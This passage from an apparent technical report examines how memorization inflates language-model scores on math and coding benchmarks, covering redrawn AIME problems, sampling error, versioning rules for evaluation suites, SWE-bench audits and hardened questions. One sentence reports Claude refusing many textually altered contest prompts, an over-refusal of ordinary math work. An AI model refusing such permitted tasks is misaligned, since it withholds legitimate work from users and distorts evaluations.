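The best-known result in GSM-Symbolic came from another experiment. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a seemingly relevant but useless detail to each question, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%. They did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set of 945 written by Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the new set than on the same questions without the added details.

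But many of the details could be read as relevant. If a question gives the price of an item and adds that "last month they were on sale for €12 each", a reader could reasonably wonder which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 details irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The sample is small, with a standard error of about 2 points for a model that scores 95%, so a loss of 3 or 4 points could have gone undetected. Still, the large drops seem to have come mainly from ambiguous questions.

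The choice of questions also matters in *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark that changes the meaning as well as the wording of GSM8K questions. Without filtering, scores fell by 1.1% to 4.8% across five models (Grok 3, GPT-4.1, two versions of Llama 4, and Llama 3.1), and Grok 3's drop was not significant. With the strictest of five filters, the same models' scores fell by 12% to 14%. Either range alone could mislead a reader about how robust the models are.

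### Changes that keep the method and changes that break it

A model can be familiar with a problem's answer or with the method for solving it. Changing the numbers tests only for the first, because a memorized method still works. Huang, Guo and colleagues tested for both in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two slightly changed versions of each. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved with the same method, while the old method fails on the hard version.

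For example, one original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups qualify, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third must each have been sitting next to the second. Only 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the original condition instead and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

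Most of the 18 models handled the simple changes well. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple changes and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. The hard problems require more advanced mathematics, so the larger drops aren't due to unfamiliarity alone. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes and estimated that 40% came from reusing a remembered method or assumption. Their estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%.

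Huang and colleagues took 164 problems from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 from its test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. Averaged over the 18 models, the simple changes lowered scores by 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems. MetaMath-13B, a model tuned for mathematics, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Harder numbers would have lowered scores on both sets, unless the students happened to make harder changes to the training problems. This is fairly strong evidence that familiarity can raise scores, at least for some models.

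Huang and colleagues note that they did not see the huge gaps found with Functional MATH. Newer models were probably more robust, but the two results are not directly comparable because Functional MATH required four correct answers per problem.

### VeRA's results

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from late 2025 on four benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times, and its score is the percentage of correct responses. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

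| Benchmark | Source problems | New questions | Original score | Redrawn score | Change in points (95% interval) | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 (−0.9 to +1.6) | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 (−3.0 to +0.9) | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 (−9.8 to −4.3) | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 (−17.0 to −11.4) | 16 of 16 |

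The drops on AIME 2024 varied widely between models. MiniMax M2 fell from 84.7% to 55.7%, while GPT-5.1-chat-latest fell only from 48.7% to 46.0%. The ranking also changed. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth place on the original problems and came twelfth on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro was first on both, with 94.0% and 81.3%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME drops to familiarity and use the other benchmarks as controls. If VeRA's rewriting had made questions unclear or given them wrong labels, scores should also have fallen on GSM8K and Beyond-AIME, which the same pipeline rewrote. If hard problems always became harder when redrawn, scores should have fallen on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as AIME's. Beyond-AIME's average fell by only 1.0 point. Eleven of its 100 "new" questions restate the source problem, but leaving them out would increase the drop only to about 1.2 points.

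The remaining difference is how widely the problems have circulated. AIME problems and their solutions appear on many websites, while Beyond-AIME is much less widely used. GSM8K is even better known than AIME, but its questions are so easy that models can solve them without having memorized them. The drop was also half as large for AIME 2025, whose problems had been public for a year less.

Cheng and colleagues then checked two other explanations for the difference between the years. GPT-5 might have changed the 2024 problems more than the 2025 ones, so they gave each new question an edit score, which is the average of two distances:

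- the relative change in each number, counting any change of 100% or more as 1, averaged over the slots;
- the number of words or word parts that changed, divided by the length of the original question.

The mean edit score was 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025, so the amount of editing was about the same. The result might also have depended on how GPT-5 writes variants, so the comparison was repeated with two other models writing them.

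| Writer of the variants | Drop on AIME 2024 | Drop on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.1 points | 6.3 points |

Independent evidence suggests that models have seen these problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, mentions earlier findings that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

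### How much familiarity would explain the drop?

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of familiarity would have to be. Suppose a model can solve a share s of a benchmark's problems by itself. Suppose also that it remembers enough about a share m of them to get the originals right whether or not it could have solved them. If the two are unrelated, its original score is m + (1 − m)s. Its redrawn score is s, so the drop is

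m(1 − s).

For AIME 2024, s is 0.70 and the drop is 0.142, so m is about 0.48. The average model would need to have memorized about half the problems. The same calculation gives an m of 0.25 for AIME 2025 and 0.02 for Beyond-AIME.

The formula also shows why an easy benchmark is a weak control. Even if the models had memorized the answers to 48% of GSM8K, they would lose only 2.3 points on redrawn questions, because they can solve about 95% of the questions anyway. They gained 0.35 points, more than the formula predicts, perhaps because the redrawn questions had plainer wording. Beyond-AIME is therefore the more important control.

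All this assumes that the new problems are as difficult as the old ones.

### Two failures

Cheng and colleagues describe two problems that a model solved in the original version but not in the redrawn one. The first, from AIME 2024, asks how many ways white and black chips can be placed on a 5 × 5 grid, with at most one chip in each cell. All chips in the same row or column must have the same color, and it must be impossible to add another chip without breaking these rules. The answer is 902. The redrawn version has a 1 × 2 grid, which DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking treated as 2 × 2.

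The new problem is far easier than the old one. A grid with one row must be all white or all black, so the answer is 2, and finding it takes no theory. For a 2 × 2 grid, the answer would be 6. Harder numbers can't explain this mistake. It looks very much as if the model treated the grid as square because the original grid is square.

In the second problem, each corner of a regular octagon is randomly red or blue, and the solver finds the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one used to be. The contest asks for the sum of the probability's numerator and denominator. The redrawn version uses a 12-sided polygon with green and purple corners, and its probability is 547/2,048, so the correct answer is 2,595. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon but answered 2,685 for the new problem. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model's method worked for up to four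 purple corners and failed at five, as if it had reused the octagon's solution beyond the cases it covers.

This example is less convincing because the new problem requires more work. In the octagon, a suitable rotation always exists if there are three or fewer blue corners and never exists if there are more than four, so only colorings with exactly four need detailed counting. The table shows the corresponding numbers for the 12-sided polygon.

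| Purple corners | Colorings | Colorings with a suitable rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 299 | 299 |
| 4 | 495 | 447 |
| 5 | 792 | 276 |
| 6 | 924 | 72 |
| 7 or more | 1,586 | 0 |

The total is 1,094 out of 4,096, or 547/2,048. The solver has to count three difficult cases instead of one, and a model that had never seen the octagon problem could easily make a mistake in one of them. Gemini's answer corresponds to 1,274 colorings, 180 too many.

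### Are the new problems harder?

The polygon problem shows that a redrawn question can keep the same computation and still change in difficulty. Contest setters choose numbers that let a problem be solved in a few minutes without a calculator, and generators usually aren't designed to do this. The edit score doesn't show whether a question has become harder, because it measures only how much the question has changed. It even gives the same value to a number that doubles and one that grows a thousandfold. In the triangle problem, changing R from 13 to 89 and r from 6 to 22 counts as the maximum change for both numbers, but the answer is still 6Rr and the work is hardly any harder.

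Beyond-AIME only partly answers this objection. It shows that VeRA's rewriting doesn't make hard problems harder in general, but a few of the 30 AIME 2024 problems could still have become much harder by chance.

Redrawing also removes a useful hint. *Thinking Machines* (2025) notes that every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that recognizes an AIME problem and gets 2,685 can therefore reject that result and try again. In the redrawn version, the correct answer is 2,595, so this check no longer helps and may even steer the model away from a correct result. Losing the check might explain part of both AIME drops. But both years have the same rule, so it would not explain why 2024 fell twice as far unless many more of the 2024 variants had answers above 999, which anyone with the published questions could count.

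Changing a problem's text without changing its numbers leaves this hint in place. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on AIME 2024 and 2025 problems altered with 13 kinds of textual change. The leading models mostly did well, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts and so scored lower for a reason unrelated to mathematical ability. The open-weight models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average. The leading models' success doesn't contradict VeRA's result, because a model that recognizes a garbled problem can still remember its answer.

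Cheng and colleagues suggest a better test: redrawing a set of problems published after the models' training data ends. No model can be familiar with such problems, so if scores still fall when they are redrawn, the new versions must be harder. The contest takes place every February, so the 2026 problems would suit their 16 models, all released in 2025. With the programs already written, the test would cost roughly $330 for the 30 specifications, plus the expense of running the models.

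### Thirty problems are a small sample

Cheng and colleagues calculated the published interval for AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, from the 16 models' separate drops, as if the models were a random sample and the problems were fixed. The interval therefore indicates how much the average drop might change with a different selection of similar models, but not how much it might change with 30 other problems.

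For the same reason, the drop in all 16 models' scores is weaker evidence than it seems. If three of the 60 new questions happened to be very hard, every model would lose points on them.

Chance enters a redrawn test at three levels. The drop differs between families, instances of one family differ in difficulty, and a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let F be the number of families, M the number of new instances per family, K the number of responses per question and A the number of models. The standard error of the average drop is approximately the square root of

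σ_F²/F + σ_I²/(FM) + σ_R²/(FMKA) + σ_R²/(FKA).

Here σ_F, σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations between families, instances and responses. The last two terms cover responses to the new and original questions. This assumes that the models' random errors are independent.

Cheng and colleagues report scores by model but not by problem, so the standard deviations here are assumptions. A standard deviation of 30 points between families is plausible. If four of the 30 problems went from always solved to never solved and the rest stayed the same, the average drop would be 13 points and the standard deviation about 34. The other values below are also illustrations.

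| Source of chance | Assumed standard deviation | Number in the AIME 2024 test | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 30 points | 30 | 5.5 points |
| Instances | 20 points | 60 | 2.6 points |
| Responses to new questions | 40 points | 4,800 | 0.6 points |
| Responses to originals | 40 points | 2,400 | 0.8 points |
| All together | | | 6.1 points |

With a standard error of 6.1 points, the 95% interval for the drop on AIME 2024 would run from about 2 to 27 points instead of 11 to 17. The drop on AIME 2025 would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The 7-point difference between the two years would have a standard error of 8.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Even the 13.2-point difference between AIME 2024 and Beyond-AIME, where the drop was smaller, would be slightly less than two standard errors.

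Drawing 20 new instances per family instead of two would reduce the total only from 6.1 to 5.6 points. Halving the largest contribution would require 120 families instead of 30. A suite can produce any number of questions, but for this purpose its size is the number of source problems. The results with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as writers make it less likely that a few unlucky instances caused the drop, but they don't remove this limitation, because all three models rewrote the same 30 problems.

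If the claim is only that models do worse on new versions of these 30 problems, differences between families don't matter, because all the families are in the test. The standard error is then about 2.8 points, and the drop is clearly real. The wider margin applies to the claim that circulation caused the drop, because the two AIME years and Beyond-AIME differ in their problems as well as in how widely people have shared them. The evidence for that claim is good but not conclusive. It consists of the controls, other signs that models know these problems, and mistakes such as the one with the 1 × 2 grid. More contest years would strengthen it considerably, but some problems are hard to rewrite with variables. *VAR-MATH* (2025), an earlier benchmark of this kind, could use only 24 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025.

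### How to report a redrawn test

Cheng and colleagues recommend reporting the original and redrawn scores together, along with a measure of how much a model's results change and controls such as GSM8K and Beyond-AIME. Readers can't judge a model's familiarity with the original problems from the redrawn score alone. Reporting only the change can also mislead, because a weak model that fails both versions has a change of zero.

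Functional MATH's measure of change required more correct answers on the new questions than on the originals, which such a measure should not do. Averaging over all responses avoids this problem. A tester can also report how often a model that solves an original question solves its new versions. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will score below 100% on this, so the tester should compare that rate with how often the model solves the original a second time.

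The tester should give all models the same instances from several draws, as the VeRA paper recommends. An easy draw then raises every model's score, so most of its effect cancels when a reader compares two models. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole families of related questions rather than single questions, because versions of one problem are not independent. Długosz and colleagues did this for GSM-Symbolic, as did *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*.

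Results for each family would let readers calculate these intervals themselves and see whether a few problems caused most of the drop. The tester should also count refusals and unfinished responses separately, and state how many new answers fall outside the original contest's range. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about how models solve olympiad-style problems, lists examples of leading models doing worse on altered versions. These examples are useful illustrations of what can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it happens.

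Cheng and colleagues' scores for two models show how the controls help a reader.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 high, original | GPT-5.1 high, redrawn | MiniMax M2, original | MiniMax M2, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Beyond-AIME | 71.6% | 73.0% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 88.7% | 88.3% | 76.7% | 57.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 92.0% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 55.7% |

The two models are about 7 points apart on the original AIME 2024 problems and almost 20 apart on the redrawn ones. MiniMax M2 lost many points on both AIME years but few on Beyond-AIME, as one would expect if its training data included the AIME contest problems. GPT-5.1 high lost almost 17 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.4 on AIME 2025. Its training data may have included more of the 2024 problems than the 2025 ones, or some of the redrawn 2024 problems may be harder than the originals. Results for each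 problem would help decide between these explanations.

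## How can a suite be repaired or made harder without invalidating earlier scores?

Any suite that outsiders check will need repairs, often after people have published scores on it. Scores from before and after a repair may not measure the same thing. If the makers leave the fault in place, scores stay comparable but remain wrong. The part of the suite they change determines how much the earlier scores can still be used as evidence.

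### What each change does to a score

A model's response depends on the question's text and the test conditions, such as the time limit and the available tools. The response's grade also depends on the label and the checker. If a repair changes only the label or the checker, a tester who kept the responses can grade them again, but a repair that changes the question or the test conditions requires running the model again.

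| Change | Earlier scores | What the tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same programs | Comparable, apart from sampling error | Report which draw each score refers to |
| Reworded template | Not comparable for that family | Run the models on the reworded questions |
| Narrower input range | Comparable after recalculation | Drop responses to excluded questions, and reweight the rest if their frequencies changed |
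| Wider input range | Incomplete | Run the models on questions from the added range |
| Corrected answer program | Comparable after recalculation | Grade the stored responses against the new labels |
| New family | Still valid for the old families | Run the models on the new family before comparing totals |
| Changed checker | Usually comparable after recalculation | Grade the stored responses again |
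| New time limit or tools | Not comparable | Run the models again |

Rewording a question can change scores, because language models can be very sensitive to a question's form. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports several models' accuracy on the same multiple-choice science questions in two formats. The first compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, and the second showed the model lettered options. Switching from the first to the second raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. These are old models, and most repairs change a question far less. Still, the result means that old scores can't be corrected by measuring the average effect of a rewording on a few models and adding it to every other model's score.

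The example with rows of objects shows how to recalculate a score after a change in range. To estimate a model's score under the corrected generator, a tester drops any responses about 20 rows of 21 objects, which were out of range. The tester then gives half weight to responses for the other pairs in which *b* is one more than *a*, because the faulty generator drew those pairs twice as often as the rest. This doesn't work for a wider range, because there are no responses to the added questions.

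Agent tasks can be harder to regrade after a checker changes. The tester can regrade the work only if they saved the finished files as well as the agent's last message. If the agent could run the checker while it worked, a different checker might have led it to act differently, so the tester needs a new run.

Even the rule for averaging can change a score. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions, and Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over subjects instead of questions moves results by several points. A suite's makers must choose whether to average over questions or families. If they later change the rule, testers can recalculate the totals from the score on each question.

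### Two numbers for every specification

These differences suggest a versioning rule with two numbers for each specification. The makers raise the first number when a fair comparison requires new responses, as after a rewording. They raise the second when testers can update old scores from stored responses. They raise neither for a change, such as faster code, that leaves every question, label and grade the same, which they can confirm by regenerating an archived test and comparing checksums. A new family starts at version 1.0. The suite's version is the list of its families' versions, and anyone who publishes a score states that list and the draw.

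The hardened triangle problem from VeRA is a good test of the rule. Its 60° angle can be read in two ways, one giving the labelled answer of 600 and the other giving 375. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of 100 questions, five of them from this family. Its answers match the label on two of the five and are correct under the alternative reading on the remaining three.

The makers could let the checker accept both answers. This changes only the grades, so the specification goes from version 1.0 to 1.1, and the model's score rises to 73% without a new run. They could instead reword the template to say that the angle AIO, inside the triangle, is 60°. The label is still 600, but the old responses don't show how the model would have answered the clearer question. The specification therefore becomes version 2.0, and every model has to answer the five questions again. The other 95 responses can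 be reused if the model and the settings are the same.

It makes sense to do both, because the first repair keeps the old scores usable and the second gives future testers a better question. A retired model can't be tested on the new wording, but it keeps its score on version 1.1, and readers can still compare it with newer models on the 95 unchanged questions.

### Should the version number affect the draw?

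Repairs also raise the question of what goes into the hash that fixes each draw. The first version of the VeRA paper leaves the version number out. The third includes it in its list of identifiers but not in the formula in its main text.

Both choices have a drawback, which is easy to see with the toy hash. For source problem 7, generator 1 and sampling index 17, the random seed is 46 and the question is about 16 rows of 7 objects plus 10 more. Suppose the makers now allow at most five objects left over. The seed is still 46, but the same random numbers now give 16 rows of 7 plus 5 more, and the label changes from 122 to 117. The identifiers 7, 1 and 17 therefore name two different questions, and anyone who finds them in an old paper and runs the current programs will get the wrong one.

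Adding the version to the hash as a fourth identifier prevents this confusion, but then every repair regenerates all the questions in the family. For version 1, the last step of the hash is (46 + 1) × 31 = 1,457, with remainder 43, which gives 18 rows of 8 objects plus 7 more. For version 2, the remainder is 74, and the question becomes 11 rows of 18 plus 5 more, even if the makers have not changed the generator. Correcting the answer program should only require regrading the stored responses, but with the version in the hash, the correction also replaces the questions, so those responses can't be reused.

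Redrawing the questions also adds noise. If one version number covers the whole suite, the scores of a model that averages 70% will differ by more than six points between the old and new sets of 100 questions about a third of the time, by chance alone. That could easily hide the effect of the repair.

Each instance should have an identifier that is separate from its random seed. The identifier should include the version, so that it never refers to two different questions. The seed can leave out the version and come from a hash of the source problem, the generator, the sampling index and a draw number, which the makers raise only when they want fresh questions. Most repairs then leave most questions unchanged. A repaired generator may still use the same random numbers differently, so the makers should also archive the values assigned to each question's variables and run them through the repaired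 answer program. If a set of values fails a stricter validity check, as R = 10 and r = 6 would in the triangle family, they need to replace only that question.

### How existing projects number their tests

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, faced this problem early because many of their benchmarks are simulated environments. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) guaranteed that they would raise an environment's version number whenever they changed it, since results from before and after the change would not be comparable. The number is part of the environment's name, so CartPole-v0 becomes CartPole-v1 if it changes, and a paper that gives the full name also states the version. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, has kept this convention for any change in an environment's behavior, according to *Gymnasium* (2024).

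Gymnasium's simulated robot environments have reached version 5. Earlier versions fixed configuration errors or moved the robots to new simulation software. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes how version 5 corrects mistakes in the rewards. Robots could collect a reward for being in a "healthy" position when they were not, and a penalty for contact forces had always been zero. Hundreds of papers had already used these environments. The faults can't be removed from the published results, but readers can tell from the version number which results they affect.

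Old versions also have to remain usable. Versions 2 and 3 of the robots depend on a software package that nobody maintains anymore, which was preventing Gymnasium from supporting Python 3.13. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the developers moved both versions to a separate project in June 2025, where researchers can still run them. The same notes record a small repair in April 2026, when the developers raised the Taxi environment to version 4 because its rainy-weather option had not worked as documented.

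The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program that runs many language-model benchmarks in a uniform way. Its *Task Configuration Reference* tells task authors to raise a task's version for any breaking change and to document the change. But the version is optional, and task authors have to judge which changes are breaking. Biderman and colleagues, who developed the harness, report that users commonly state which version of the whole program they used. That is enough to find the right code, but two program versions can differ in many ways that don't affect the task in question. The harness can also save every model output so that it can be regraded later.

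Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, has more detailed rules. Under its *Task Versioning*, each task has a number and a letter, such as 3-D. The developers raise the number when results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the prompt, data or scoring. They raise the letter when people have to call the task differently, for example because a setting has a new name. Neither ever goes back down. Two test logs with the same number are comparable even if their letters differ, as Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* confirms.

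MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents, dropped a whale-recognition competition in version 3-A on February 19, 2026, because it was no longer available. On February 26, version 4-B extended a time limit to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the second change to show how a newer model might look better only because it had more time. To compare the models fairly, testers can run the old model on the new version or the new model on the old version.

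But the longer time limit is the more serious change because it requires a new run. After the whale competition disappeared, anyone with the old results could drop it and recalculate the average. Inspect Evals raises its comparability number by one in both cases, so users have to read the changelog to find out whether they need a new run. If it had separate major and minor numbers for comparability, the longer time limit would have raised the major number and the loss of the competition the minor one. The distinction matters most for agent tests, which can be expensive to repeat.

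A version number is useful only if it appears next to the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that public leaderboards record the environment version for every result. It also suggests publishing the software environment as a fixed package with a hash, so that its dependencies can't change unnoticed.

### Corrected releases of fixed lists

A fixed list can also be corrected and republished under a new name. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects by running tests on their fixes. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug descriptions were too vague. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review removed problems without rewriting them, so a tester with old results for each problem could have recalculated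 a score on the 500, provided the software environment had not changed.

The corrected list had many faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

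The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that GPT-5.2 had such knowledge. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a detail from the software's release notes.

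If OpenAI had removed the 82 problems and recalculated everyone's scores, the new scores would have been biased. The auditors looked only at problems that a strong model tended to fail, so they were likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lax. Removing the flawed problems could have raised the best score from 80.9% to as much as 97%, while leaving in any undeserved passes among the 362 unaudited problems. To avoid this bias, an audit should include a random sample of the problems that models get right.

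A new version would not have solved the other problem either, because every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew that recommendation on July 8, after finding that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit in detail. Each replacement breaks the series of scores, and the new benchmark may be no better than the old one.

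Humanity's Last Exam probably needs several kinds of repair, since an automated audit by Wang and colleagues flagged major issues in many of its questions. Correcting a wrong reference answer would require only regrading, but an unclear question would have to be reworded and the models run on it again. Anyone comparing scores from early 2025 and late 2026 should check that they refer to the same list of questions, because the exam's name alone doesn't show this.

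### Harder problems are new tests

VeRA's hardened specifications are meant for suites on which models answer nearly everything correctly, a problem that repairs don't fix. Each hardened problem has its own answer program, so it is a new test rather than a new version of the old one, and it should have its own identifier with a link to the source problem. One source problem can also lead to several hardened specifications. In the first version, the pipeline took at most two questions from any one proposal, so the five hardened questions for a problem could come from three or more programs. A label such as "the hardened version of problem 10" would not identify which program produced the question.

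The link is still useful because it lets researchers compare scores on each source problem with scores on its descendants. Cheng and colleagues did this for four sources. The table shows average accuracy across the same 16 models. The last column covers a separate set, for which GPT-5 produced up to five more candidates per problem and picked the one it judged hardest. Except for the old AIME problems, the hardened figures cover the questions that experts accepted, some after repair.

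| Source | Original problems | Hardened | Hardest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 (265 problems, unaudited) | 89.8% | 73.6% | – |
| AIME 2024, second paper (14 problems) | 84.9% | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME (100 problems) | 58.3% | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| AMO-Bench (50 problems) | 31.8% | 44.6% | 40.2% |

Hardening made the two AIME sets more difficult, had almost no effect on Beyond-AIME, and made AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems, considerably easier. Before the audit, 15 of the 16 models scored higher on the hardened AMO-Bench questions than on the originals.

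Even the drop on AIME 2024 may have little to do with harder mathematics. Hardening problems from that year lowered scores by 16.2 points, but redrawing problems without changing the computation lowered them by 14.2. This suggests that most of the drop could come from unfamiliarity, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different selections of problems. Comparing hardened and redrawn questions from the same source problems would separate the two effects.

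The audit itself changed these averages very little. Hardened scores on the three audited sources rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points, although the experts had repaired or removed about a quarter of the questions overall. This suggests that the older results are still useful as a rough guide. But an average over 16 models can hide larger changes for one model, and a repair that doesn't change scores may still matter to someone who uses the questions for another purpose.

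Choosing the hardest candidate lowered scores by a further 10.1 points on AIME 2024 and 4.4 on each of the other two sources. It also selected more faulty questions. On AMO-Bench, the experts initially accepted 54.0% of the chosen candidates, compared with 63.5% of the ordinary hardened ones, and the other sources showed the same pattern. A question with a wrong label looks very hard because a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. The score gap between the two sets remained after the audit, so faults don't explain it, but selecting for difficulty still calls for more careful checking.

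The AIME 2024 set of hardest candidates is also tiny, with only 14 questions. Three needed repair, and no model solved any of them before or after the repairs. Those three questions account for 21 of the 41 points that the average model missed.

Using GPT-5 as both writer and judge may also affect the ranking. On the original Beyond-AIME problems, GPT-5 high came sixth of the 16 models with 68.0%. On the unaudited hardened questions, it came first with 77.6%. The three OpenAI models gained 6.5 points on average, while the other 13 lost 0.9. A model might find questions easier if a related model wrote them or rejected those it couldn't judge. The old AIME problems show no such advantage, so the evidence is mixed. A second set of hardened questions, written and judged by another company's model, would help test whether the choice of model affects the ranking.

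### Why the hardest set became easier

A hardened question has to pass tests that the original didn't have to pass. If a change makes an olympiad problem even harder, GPT-5 will often fail to write a correct program for it, or the judge will fail to recognize its answer, so the changes that pass are more likely to be the easy ones. Experts initially accepted 90.0% of the hardened questions from AIME 2024, 73.0% of those from Beyond-AIME, and 63.5% of those from AMO-Bench, which also suggests that the pipeline works less well on hard material.

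Changing a very hard problem also tends to make it more ordinary. It may be hard because its conditions fit together in an unusual way, and most changes will disturb that. An answer program may compute the answer by searching through many cases, which is practical only if the numbers are fairly small. A model can then sometimes search the same cases and avoid the clever argument that the original problem required.

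A "hardened" label describes the writer's intent, so the makers should measure a set's difficulty before advertising it as harder. They should test it on models that had no part in writing or selecting the questions.

### Does difficulty settle near 57%?

Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the averages of the four sources:

hardened accuracy ≈ 30 + 0.47 × original accuracy.

On the line, accuracy is the same before and after hardening at about 57%, which Cheng and colleagues call the certifiable difficulty level. The line implies that problems models solve more often than this become harder, and problems they solve less often become easier. If someone hardened a set repeatedly and the same line applied each time, an accuracy of 85% would fall to about 70%, then 63%, then 60%, and gradually approach 57%. This is an extrapolation, because Cheng and colleagues hardened each source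 only once.

Every source is within two points of the line, and the crossing point stays between 56% and 60% whichever source is left out. But four sources are few for fitting a line with two free parameters. Under the usual assumptions for such a fit, the 95% interval for the crossing point is about 48% to 65%.

Familiarity with the AIME problems could shift the crossing point further. Redrawing the 2024 problems lowered scores by 14.2 points. If familiarity added that much to both AIME sources, the corrected line would cross at about 66%. The effect on the 1983 to 2001 problems is unknown because Cheng and colleagues did not report redrawn versions of them.

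The level also depends heavily on the model. The same calculation with each model's own unaudited scores gives about 76% for GPT-5.1 high and 32% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so the 57% figure is an average for 16 models from late 2025 rather than a fixed property of the method. The level also varies with the selection rule, since the line for the hardest candidates crosses at 47.5%.

The general pattern is more believable than the number. GPT-5 made easy sources harder and the hardest source easier, as we would expect if the pipeline can certify problems only up to a certain difficulty. A stronger writer and judge might raise that limit. But stronger models will also solve more of the published questions, so a suite's makers will have to keep hardening it and measuring the result with current models.

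## If the programs are public, can developers train on them?

Yes. Anyone who can draw test questions from a specification suite can also draw practice questions, and the answer program labels those too. Whether this spoils the test depends on what a model learns from the practice. In the triangle family, where the answer is always 6Rr, it could learn three things:

- particular instances, such as the answer 420 for R = 14 and r = 5;
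- the family's procedure, which is to multiply the two radii together and then by six;
- more geometry in general, so that it can derive the formula and solve other problems too.

Fresh draws rule out only memorized answers. A model that has memorized the procedure gets every new draw right, even if it couldn't derive the formula. It may learn the formula without practice questions, because the published answer program contains it and can enter training data along with other public code. The hardened version of the problem distinguishes models that memorized the procedure from those with the general skill. With R = 15, r = 5 and an angle AIO of 60°, the memorized formula gives 450, but the correct answer is 600.

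### A generator is also a source of training data

Developers now commonly train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's practice answers. In the cycle *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several responses to a question, and a verifier gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. The training software then adjusts the model to make the rewarded responses more likely. If the question is how many apples Priya has left and three of eight responses give the correct answer, 25, those three get the reward.

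A specification suite supplies almost everything developers need for training. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) define a training environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. These closely match the three main parts of a VeRA specification. Generated questions are also cheap. Zeng and colleagues put the cost of DeepMath-103K, a fixed training set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, at roughly $138,000. VeRA's specifications for GSM8K cost about $100 and can produce any number of questions.

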